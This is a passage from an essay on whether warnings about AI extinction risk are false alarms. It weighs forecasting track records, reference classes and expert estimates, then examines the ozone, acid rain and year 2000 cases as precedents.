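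Failing to warn can also damage trust. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that people trusted the National Weather Service less both after false alarms and after tornadoes it had failed to predict. In Ukraine, Van Dijcke and colleagues found that people responded less to alerts over time, and could not explain this by people learning that the alerts were unreliable. The response was weakest where people had recently spent the longest under alarm, which looks more like exhaustion than disbelief and suggests that people can tire even of sound warnings.

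Mackie reports that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last alarm was false, although repeated false alarms can still wear them down. The wording of a warning also seems to matter. *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015) describes an experiment in which people were more likely to trust and follow a weather warning that included a probability. None of this research is about warnings of extinction, which come from many competing sources over decades and don't tell people to take shelter. It gives some support to the worry that false alarms reduce trust, but not to the idea that people will ignore a forecaster after a single false alarm.

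### Whether AI safety advocates have cried wolf

At a *New York Times* conference, the paper's columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates have a crying-wolf problem, because companies keep releasing new systems without the world ending. Critics who make this charge seldom cite a forecast that has failed. OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 model in 2019 over concerns about misuse such as disinformation, not extinction. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models gave no date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton said in the same year that AI smarter than people might be five to twenty years away, a range that ends in 2043.

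The critics can point to a 2023 proposal by The Future Society, a nonprofit, for strict controls on a class of models that it thought could pose an existential risk. The class was broad enough to include some models that companies had already released. The proposal was a recommendation rather than a prediction, but people who hear enough recommendations like it will reasonably feel that they have been warned.

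Alexander defends repeated warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In his example, a doctor tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug because it might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor was never wrong, because he claimed only that each dose might be dangerous. Alexander thinks warnings about successively larger AI models are like this.

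He also describes a case where the defense fails. A woman he calls Penny Panic warns before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. The Republicans win several times and democracy survives. Nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election, so people should stop listening to her, and they should stop sooner if she claimed to be 98% sure than if she said 2%.

Much of the disagreement is over whether AI is more like the drug or the elections. Every drug is toxic at some dose, and Alexander says it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous. But his examples of danger are hacking important systems and helping terrorists. Someone could agree that AI will become that dangerous without agreeing that more powerful AI would kill everyone.

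A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked when the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless. Another replied with the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen within the next 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. One day without the event should hardly change that person's mind, but after 990 such days they should be down to about even odds. This calculation works only for people who have said roughly when they expect the event.

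Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, makes a different complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that alarm about the imminent arrival of human-level AI made AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be and drowned out calmer predictions. If he is right, a warning can do harm even when nobody takes precautions, and that harm belongs in *C* as well. Marcus wants much more work on AI safety, so he objects to the wording and timing of the alarm.

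Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, worries instead that people who see real risks from AI are afraid to mention them in case nothing happens and their whole movement loses credibility. She writes on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that she isn't aware of anyone in AI safety who cried wolf over an earlier GPT model, but she regrets having been quick to say so, because the denial implies that even one false alarm would be shameful. She would rather keep detailed records of people's predictions and score them properly.

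## The view that the record says little either way

Both sides can cite many examples. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people have often played down catastrophic risks, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) answers that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came. Yudkowsky himself once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But the reviewer concedes that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

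Yudkowsky's failed forecast is a good reason to discount his confidence. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and it is no evidence about Hubinger's judgment, because Hubinger had nothing to do with the forecast. People who hold the third view think most of the examples on either side are even weaker evidence.

### What one failed fear can show

In April 2024 Scott Alexander wrote an essay about a social media thread that, as he describes it, argued that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be safe. He compares this to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly thought that halibut weren't fish. One mistaken belief about coffee is no better evidence about AI than one mistaken belief about halibut.

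Alexander then looks for a better argument behind the story and suggests that people may tell it as a counterexample. Coffee refutes the claim that everything people fear is dangerous, but nobody claims that. Counterexamples only work against people who are certain. They have more force against Lewis, who would lower his confidence in the next forecast of doom to zero, because a single correct warning shows that zero is too low.

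The story may instead be a reminder of a rule of thumb, that people often panic over harmless things. But people also stay calm about deadly things, as they did for a long time about tobacco. To use the rule, you would have to show that people panic over harmless things more often than they stay calm about deadly ones. Alexander thinks that nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible. Appealing to bias doesn't help, because for every tendency to worry too much you can name an opposite tendency to avoid frightening thoughts. He is too pessimistic about counting, since meteorologists have counted false alarms for tornadoes, but those counts wouldn't settle much about AI. He admits that if people had to produce such figures before using any rule of thumb, more than 90% of discussion would have to stop.

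His last attempt treats the story as one small piece of evidence among many. Suppose someone argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If a hundred things matter in a war, each country will be better at some of them, and a person looking for Russian advantages is bound to find one. Hearing about the tanks should hardly change your mind, though you would learn a little if tanks had been picked at random from the hundred.

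Suppose you don't know whether 80% of all warnings are false alarms or only 40%. A warning drawn at random is twice as likely to be a false alarm in the first case, so drawing a false alarm should make you think the higher figure more likely. But a critic who searches a hundred warnings for a false alarm will find one in either case, so you learn nothing about the rate when one turns up. The usual list of seven would also be easy to compile in either case, because even at the lower rate there would be about forty false alarms to choose from.

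Alexander admits that his own side argues this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander thought this was a useful caution against being sure that superintelligence is impossible, until he noticed how much it resembled the coffee argument. Experts have also called perpetual motion impossible, and they were right. Russell's conclusion is more modest, since "experts may be wrong" needs less support than "AI will be safe", but his story doesn't help estimate how likely superintelligence is.

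One of Alexander's readers argued that the list of failed forecasts is evidence that people can't predict large events at all, a defense the essay had missed. Disasters that nobody foresaw would then support the sceptics, because they are failures of prediction too. This argument is better than the one about coffee, but it counts equally against confident predictions that nothing will happen. If forecasts are worthless in both directions, we can only ask how often this kind of disaster occurs, and to answer that we need to know what kind it is.

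### Whether AI has any precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction from AI is unlike any past event. A car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough to sell insurance. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides evidence about whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

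A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use these to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

That leaves personal judgment, and people disagree widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the published chart. Few people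 changed their minds. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview well beyond AI.

Comparing forecasters' track records won't settle the matter, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. Two forecasters predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%, so he overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. For the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, the logarithmic, and about a trillion under another, the Brier score. So many are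 needed because the two disagree about only 1% of events, and even there the difference in their scores is tiny. If the cautious forecaster's lowest figure is *ε*, the number of forecasts needed grows roughly as 1/*ε*⁴ under the logarithmic rule and 1/*ε*⁶ under the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor aim these criticisms at high estimates. They suspect that forecasters exaggerate, partly because people who go into AI already believe that it will change the world. In a footnote, they set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they hold that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof. This is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't make low estimates more accurate. If no past case resembles AI closely enough to support a forecast of 10%, then failed predictions of famine can't support a forecast of zero.

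A reader of their essay made much the same objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, and the reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the danger is negligible, but the reader wanted policies that would also do some good if it is large.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, compares this kind of ignorance to having seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. You know only that between one and four of the six faces have stars, though you might estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three, the share among the faces you have seen. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI concerns the hidden faces. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may have a lot of evidence, three-quarters of it reassuring,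 or almost no evidence, divided in the same proportion, and a government would want to know which. By the same reasoning, a failed forecast of famine is useful only if it reveals one of the hidden faces.

### Which past cases to use

Others prefer a poor comparison to none. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collects dozens of possible comparisons and works out what each would imply about the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years.

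| AI compared with | Average implied chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| The arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, and the figure can vary nearly as much within a single row. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out soon after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if humans are the only relevant species. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other great apes, so averaging over all eight great ape species lowers the rate to 6.25%, and averaging over some 450 primates lowers it to 0.11%. One reason to include the other primates is that chimpanzees, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out, are much cleverer than mice, yet they never controlled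 what happened to mice.

The figure for inventions is even less certain. No invention has wiped out humanity, so Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. With *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives 1/(2 + 2*n*). Sorting the inventions into nine broad categories gives 5%, while counting about eighty separately gives 0.6%. The result depends mainly on how finely the inventions are divided, and Freitas-Groff suggests treating it as an upper bound.

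In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would describe today's systems rather than the ones people are worried about. Freitas-Groff tried this extrapolation and got 0.07%, but found that none of the statistical distributions he used fitted the data.

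Critics such as Mueller prefer to compare AI forecasts with earlier predictions of doom. If only extinction counts, none has come true, but nobody would have survived to record one that had. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post on LessWrong, includes a tally by Will Petillo of four predictions that had the support of many relevant experts. He counts overpopulation as a mistake and the other three, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war, as real dangers that people wholly or partly averted. Petillo compiled the list from memory and admits that his verdicts are subjective, so it is no better a sample than the critics' list. But it shows how much the answer changes when only warnings from experts are counted.

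The critics' reference class may also be smaller than it looks. *On AI Doom*, a post on the blog Newell Street, grants that if every generation had a well-reasoned case for armageddon, it would be rational to disregard the latest case. But Landau-Taylor found no popular fear before 1918 that technology would end civilization, which suggests that not every generation had such a case.

People call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise is still useful, because it shows what someone has to assume to reach a given number. To get the lowest figure in the table, you have to treat AI like an asteroid, which has no goals and can't respond to anything people do. At the other end, most of the comparisons don't support odds of extinction above one half, and the highest ten-year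 average is 3.6%, counted from the arrival of superhuman AI. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is well above that, so he needs evidence about AI itself to support it.

Jacob Steinhardt defends base rates in a similar way in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. The great catastrophes he considers were epidemics, wars and famines. Someone who expects AI to cause another catastrophe can use that record to work out which parts of the forecast are new and so need an argument.

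### The list as a starting point

The sceptics' best reply is that they offered the list as a starting point, not as proof. One of Alexander's readers argued that because most dire warnings about new technology have been wrong, you should begin by assuming that AI almost certainly won't kill everyone, and then look at the evidence. A person who can't follow the technical arguments may have to stay close to that initial assumption.

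Alexander had already given the best defense of keeping your initial opinion in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters, and found him completely convincing. Then he found the rebuttals convincing too, and after that the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones. If false arguments sound as convincing to you as true ones, being convinced by an argument is no evidence that it's true, so you should keep the opinion you started with.

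This reply succeeds for many readers of a book like Yudkowsky's. Someone who can't check the claims about how AI systems behave can reasonably finish the book impressed but unmoved. *Memetic Judo #1* accepts the track record as a valid basis for a first guess, but argues that the subject is important enough to give people a responsibility to then examine the evidence. That is fair to ask of a senator with a staff, but less fair to ask of someone who would judge the evidence no better than Alexander judged Velikovsky.

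But the reply doesn't justify a starting point of zero. Alexander accepted the view of archaeology professors rather than relying on a hunch about ancient history. Someone who does the same with AI has to choose between groups of experts. In Grace's survey, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to trust the superforecasters, because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in past research. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that everyone dies is still 0.38%, or about one in 260.

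The reply is also much less useful to people who write about AI for a living, such as Pinker, because others rely on them to judge the evidence. In a fable by Alexander, a queen appoints advisers to watch a volcano that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of erupting each year. Some of them study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. The others always say the volcano is not erupting, and because they are right 99.9% of the time, she promotes them. Eventually all her advisers agree, and their agreement makes her surer than the odds justify, although none of them has looked at the lava. A reader who doubts the danger because of the list of failed predictions, and doubts it more because a well-known sceptic dismisses it, should find out whether the sceptic has studied AI or is relying on the same list.

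## Whether ozone loss, acid rain and the year 2000 bug were averted or overstated

After people raised the alarm about the ozone layer, acid rain and the year 2000 bug, governments and companies spent heavily on precautions, and no catastrophe followed. There are two ways to estimate what would have happened if nobody had acted.

One way to judge whether precautions averted a harm is to model the world without them. Chemists who know how quickly a gas destroys ozone can calculate how much ozone would be left if factories had kept making the gas. The result depends on the accuracy of their chemistry and their estimate of how much gas the factories would have made. Another way is to compare places that took precautions with places that didn't. This requires no theory of how the harm comes about, but it can mislead if the places differed in other ways or if precautions in one place also protected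 the others.

Estimating how much ozone loss was averted requires a model, because all countries share one atmosphere and none can serve as a comparison. People in the northern hemisphere released most of the harmful gases, but the worst damage appeared over Antarctica.

### How a spray can destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it, mostly 15 to 30 kilometers up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn and skin cancer.

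The first international alarm about the ozone layer, in 1970, was over exhaust from planned fleets of supersonic airliners. Joe Farman, a British scientist who later helped to discover the Antarctic ozone hole, describes it in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The United States gave up its supersonic airliner, and the world's Concordes and Tupolev-144s never numbered more than 40. Nobody can tell whether the warning was right, because the large fleets it concerned never flew.

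Attention then moved to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs don't burn, aren't very poisonous and hardly react with anything, so they seemed ideal. But a survey published in 1973 found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where they would end up. The gases drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then goes through two reactions:

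Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃). In the second, that oxygen atom joins a free oxygen atom (O) to form ordinary oxygen, which releases the chlorine to attack more ozone. A single chlorine atom can therefore destroy thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction binds it. Farman thinks a safety assessment in 1965 would have found no reason to worry, partly because ozone outnumbers CFCs by at least 10,000 to one at the relevant heights. That ratio seems reassuring unless you know that the chlorine is reused.

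According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account, Molina and Rowland expected a loss of 7 to 13% of the ozone over the next hundred years. The Los Angeles Times (1986) gave a rule of thumb that ultraviolet radiation at the ground rises by about twice the percentage by which ozone falls, so a 10% loss would mean about 20% more radiation. It also cited a 1982 estimate by the US National Academy of Sciences that each 1% of ozone lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer. That is a serious public health problem, but Molina and Rowland did not predict mass death, and their forecast would be a prediction of doom only if the losses were much larger.

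### The estimates before 1985

Over the next ten years, scientists remeasured the reactions, added new ones to their models, and repeatedly revised their estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose.

| Year | Estimated eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1974 | 7–13% over a century |
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5%, half of it within 30 years |
| 1982 | About half the previous estimate |
| 1984 | Perhaps none, since total ozone might increase |

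The figures for 1976 and 1979 come from panels of the US National Research Council. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that a British government study published around the same time described such estimates as being of doubtful significance. Science News' *Ozone Depletion* (1982) reported the halving in its headline. The 1984 figure comes from Reason's summary of a National Academy report.

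By 1984 a sceptic had a good case. The estimates had doubled, halved and fallen almost to zero, and measurements showed no significant trend in ozone. Specialists were still studying the subject, and *Model Predictions*, a chapter of an international assessment prepared in 1985, still ranked two CFCs among the principal threats to the ozone layer. But governments were in no hurry to act, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them to little more than research and sharing information.

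In May 1985 Farman and two colleagues reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. The October level at their station had dropped by roughly a third since the 1960s, far more than anyone had predicted. Farman writes that this "took everyone by surprise, including the authors". Scientists had expected the first losses 30 to 50 kilometers above the tropics, and only very slow change in the lower stratosphere near the poles. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as suspect, and NASA scientists were still re-examining them.

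The models had left out the clouds. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is usually locked up in two harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and the two compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into single atoms, which destroy most of the ozone in the lower stratosphere within weeks. At first, some scientists thought a change in the winds might explain the hole instead. In 1987 researchers flew aircraft into the hole from southern Chile and found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the first pair of reactions, was high.

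The forecasters of 1974 were right about what would cause ozone loss but wrong about where, at what altitude and how fast it would happen. The shrinking estimates of the early 1980s would have seriously misled anyone who took them as a sign that the danger was receding, because every model left out the same thing.

### The treaty, and the world without it

The first precautions against ozone loss came before anyone had measured any damage. The United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in the late 1970s, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar action. Farman calls these the first and last clear cases of precaution in the ozone story. Du Pont, the largest producer, promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed them to be harmful, but it continued to deny until 1986 that any such evidence existed.

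Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, described the treaty as precautionary, but Farman thinks events had overtaken the negotiators. The ozone warning was therefore only partly a self-defeating prediction. It gave chemists a theory they could test as soon as the hole appeared, and diplomats were already negotiating, but governments needed to see damage before they would agree to a treaty. The treaty was also too weak at first. Projections did not show chlorine falling back to 2.5 parts per billion until governments had tightened the treaty for the third time, in 1995. Further tightening in 1997 made the projected date a few years earlier.

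To estimate what this prevented, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer...?*, simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year without limit. Their model linked ozone chemistry to the winds and to the sun's heating of the air, so changes in ozone and wind could affect each other. In the simulation, 17% of the world's 1980 ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, and the polar holes last all year. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

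In the simulation, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays constant until about 2053 and then falls almost to zero within five years, because the air has become cold enough for the cloud reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Someone watching only the tropical measurements in 2050 would have seen no sign of the coming collapse.

There is more reason to trust this model than the earlier ones, which did badly, because its chemistry includes the reactions they lacked, and scientists have since measured those reactions in the real stratosphere. Its growth rate of 3% a year is more open to question. At that rate, production doubles about every 23 years and would be some twelve times higher after 85 years. Releases grew much faster than that in the 1950s and 1960s but fell sharply in the 1970s, which Farman attributes largely to a slump in world trade.

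But the main conclusion doesn't depend on growth in emissions. If people release an amount *E* of a gas each year and the gas survives for an average of *τ* years, the quantity in the air rises until it reaches *E* × *τ*. CFC-12, the most common CFC, lasts more than a hundred years, and people released about 300,000 tonnes of it in 1970. If emissions had stayed at that level, the atmosphere would eventually have held at least 30 million tonnes, more than double the most it has ever contained. Ozone losses would have been well above anything seen so far, though probably below the 67% in the simulation.

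A stronger objection is that governments would not have let CFC emissions go unregulated until 2065. With 17% of the ozone gone and skin cancer rising, they would surely have acted by 2020, if not long before. The simulation therefore shows how large the danger was but exaggerates what the 1987 treaty achieved, since the realistic alternative was a later treaty. A later treaty would still have been much worse, because CFCs last so long that the Antarctic ozone layer will take most of a century to recover even from the damage people did before they stopped using them.

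Some critics thought the whole effort was a mistake. Lieberman, in *Doomsday Déjà vu*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, put "crisis" in quotation marks and warned governments not to repeat the errors of the Montreal Protocol in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Lieberman wrote before Newman and colleagues ran their simulation, but after the flights into the hole. By then there was little reasonable doubt that CFCs destroyed ozone, though one could still reasonably argue about the costs of replacing them.

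### What has happened to the ozone layer since

The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, said in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, reported in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the concentration of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole.

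The ozone hole still opens every spring, and its size depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, more than twice the area of the United States. Judging the treaty by a single year's hole would therefore have led to opposite conclusions in 2025 and 2026.

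NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, attributes the size of the ozone hole in 2026 to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. Large-scale waves rising from lower in the atmosphere usually disturb the vortex, but they were weak in August and September, so a larger area stayed cold enough for the destructive clouds. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at the peak they reached in 2000. This is a more modest estimate of the world without action, and it requires far fewer assumptions than a simulation running to 2065 because it holds the year's weather fixed and changes only the chemicals.

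The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a review that scientists prepare for the treaty's members, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 in the Arctic and 2066 in the Antarctic. But evidence of recovery outside the Antarctic is limited, and ozone in the lower stratosphere over the mid-latitudes has not increased as models projected. Since the upper stratosphere is recovering as expected, this discrepancy looks more like a problem with how the models represent air movement than a mistake about chlorine, but nobody has fully explained it.

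Recovery may also come later than planned because the treaty exempts feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals. When governments agreed to this exemption, they assumed that only 0.5% of the feedstock would leak and that its use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues estimate in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that about 3.6% leaks. Feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to a passage from their study quoted in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). If this continues, Reimann and colleagues expect the mid-latitude ozone layer to recover about seven years late (range 6 to 11). The treaty's members discussed feedstocks in November 2025 and postponed a decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*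 (2025).

### Acid rain and the death of Germany's forests

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide from burning coal and oil turns into sulphuric acid in the air. In 1968 scientists linked the acid in Swedish rain and rivers to emissions from other countries. The claim that acid rain killed fish in lakes and rivers was controversial for years, especially in Britain, whose power stations the Norwegians blamed. British, Norwegian and Swedish academies then studied the question together and concluded that the Norwegians were right, as Arne Semb recounts in another chapter of the European Environment Agency's report.

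Forests caused much more public alarm. Around 1980, researchers at the University of Göttingen reported widespread damage to German trees, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a series of articles about it. One of the researchers, the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich, predicted in 1981 that the first large forests would die within five years. Germans called the damage *Waldsterben*, the death of the forest, and concern about it helped make the Green Party a force in national politics.

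Scientists never agreed on what was damaging the forests. Some blamed acid in the soil, and others blamed polluted air acting directly on the needles. Many of the symptoms could have been signs of general stress, and at some sites the yellow needles pointed to a lack of magnesium. In March 1983 the German government's environmental advisers said that power stations should already have been removing sulphur from their smoke. But they were not convinced that sulphur was killing the forests, and they warned that environmental policy could lose credibility if the government relied on that explanation and it turned out to be wrong.

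West Germany went ahead with the emission cuts anyway, and its forests did not die. But the forests outlived Ulrich's five-year deadline, which ran out in 1986, before the cuts could have had much effect. West German power stations installed much of their cleaning equipment in the second half of the 1980s, and emissions across the border were still climbing. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland together emitted ten times as much sulphur dioxide in 1985 as in 1960.

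Along the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where the air contained the most sulphur, several square kilometers of spruce forest did die. Semb mentions even more serious damage in Bohemia and Poland, and West German trees near that border were in worse condition than those further away. So enough sulphur pollution can probably kill a forest, although the places also differed in altitude and exposure to the wind, and the comparison can't fully separate those effects from the pollution's. The mistake was to expect forests across the whole of West Germany to resemble the worst sites within a few years. Acid also builds up in soil over decades, so nobody can rule out that West German forests would have suffered much more by 2020 if emissions had stayed the same.

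By 2001 sulphur dioxide emissions over northern Europe had fallen by more than half from their 1980 peak, and the acid lakes were recovering slowly but steadily. The trees seemed to be improving too, although the evidence was mixed. (Large areas of German spruce have died since 2018, but from drought and bark beetles.) Acid air also corrodes stone and steel, and several later studies found that savings on the maintenance of buildings and steel structures alone more than covered the cost of reducing emissions. In terms of the cost-loss rule, the advocates had counted the wrong loss in *L*, but *L* was still greater than *C*.

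### The year 2000 bug

A program that stores years as two digits calculates the age of someone born in 1960 by subtracting 60 from the last two digits of the current year. The result is 39 in 1999 but minus 60 in 2000. The same mistake could disrupt interest payments, expiry dates and anything else that depends on the order of two dates. Programmers could fix it by storing all four digits or, more cheaply, by making the program treat low numbers such as 00 to 49 as years in the 2000s.

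Fixing the year 2000 bug meant checking an enormous number of programs. The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Commerce Department estimated the American share at about $100 billion. Some of that money paid for new computers that companies would have bought within a few years anyway.

Some failures still occurred. American intelligence agencies lost data from some spy satellites for hours and had trouble with it for days. Radiation monitors at a Japanese nuclear plant stopped working, but this did not endanger the public. In Britain, thousands of card terminals supplied by the bank HSBC stopped accepting payments a few days before the new year because they were already checking dates in January, and shops went back to paper slips. The worst known case was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant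 women and therefore their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received incorrect results, and nobody noticed until May.

Sceptics point to places that did little to prepare for the year 2000 bug. Italy, South Korea and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain. The American government was worried enough about Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova to let embassy staff and their families leave before the new year. None of these countries had noticeably more trouble than the well-prepared ones. The same was true within the United States. In September 1999 only 28% of schools had their most important systems ready, and about 1.5 million small businesses had reportedly done nothing. On the first working day of 2000, the federal agency for small businesses received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly as many as on a normal day.

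Many places that had not prepared were no longer running faulty software, so even if they came through as well as prepared places, this does not show that the preparations achieved nothing. Microsoft, IBM and other suppliers had corrected their products and sold the corrected versions everywhere. A school in Ohio or an office in Milan that bought new computers in 1998 got the corrections with them, perhaps without knowing it. Late starters could also draw on what others had learned, for instance that most of the chips built into machinery did not use the year. Russia also depended less on computers to begin with.

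The comparison therefore measures the benefit of extra local effort when suppliers had already done much of the repair work. That benefit seems to have been small for anyone who used standard products, so it is fair to criticize companies that paid consultants to test the same products repeatedly. The comparison reveals much less about a large bank or tax office that ran programs its own staff had written over thirty years, which no supplier was going to correct. Banks in the late-starting countries had mostly repaired such programs, because regulators and foreign banks insisted on it. No country left its big systems alone, so there is nothing to compare the repaired ones with.

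The first method works better for the year 2000 bug than one might expect, because engineers could set a real computer's clock forward instead of simulating a faulty one. When Chrysler did this at a car factory in the late 1990s, the security system shut down and nobody could leave. Programmers elsewhere found faults in payroll, billing and pension systems in the same way, then fixed them. These tests are direct evidence that many individual systems would have failed.

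The year 2000 faults are not evidence that civilization would have collapsed if they had not been repaired. A lasting power cut, which some forecasters expected, would have required faults in the equipment that controls the supply, and electricity companies found few of those when they tested. Most of the failures that did occur were local, and people either repaired them quickly or worked around them. But there were few failures, and repairing ten systems in January is much easier than repairing ten thousand while suppliers, banks and customers are all having the same trouble. This evidence does not show whether thousands of simultaneous failures would have set off others.

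### Verdicts

In each case people made several claims at once, and the claims deserve different verdicts.

| Claim | Verdict | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs would do serious, lasting damage to the ozone layer | Averted, after some damage | Very high |
| Two-thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065 without controls | Possible, but only if nobody reacted for decades | Low for the exact figure |
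| Acid rain would kill fish and damage lakes | Came true in part, then reduced | High |
| West Germany's forests would die within a few years | False alarm | Fairly high |
| Unrepaired computers would disrupt payments and records in 2000 | Averted | Fairly high |
| The date change would bring down power and banking | Probably a false alarm | Moderate for power, low for banking |

The narrow technical claims about acid rain and the year 2000 bug were sound, but the dramatic ones were probably overstated. Chemists underestimated ozone loss. They forecast a loss of several percent, which was too low for Antarctica and very probably would have been too low for the world if it had kept using CFCs.

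The conclusion about ozone is the most secure, because the damage began before governments acted and scientists could observe chlorine causing it. The conclusion about banks and the year 2000 bug is the least secure, because banks had more old in-house programs than almost anyone and repaired them so thoroughly that we have little idea what would have happened otherwise.

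## Famine and resource shortage: the forecasts of 1968 to 1980

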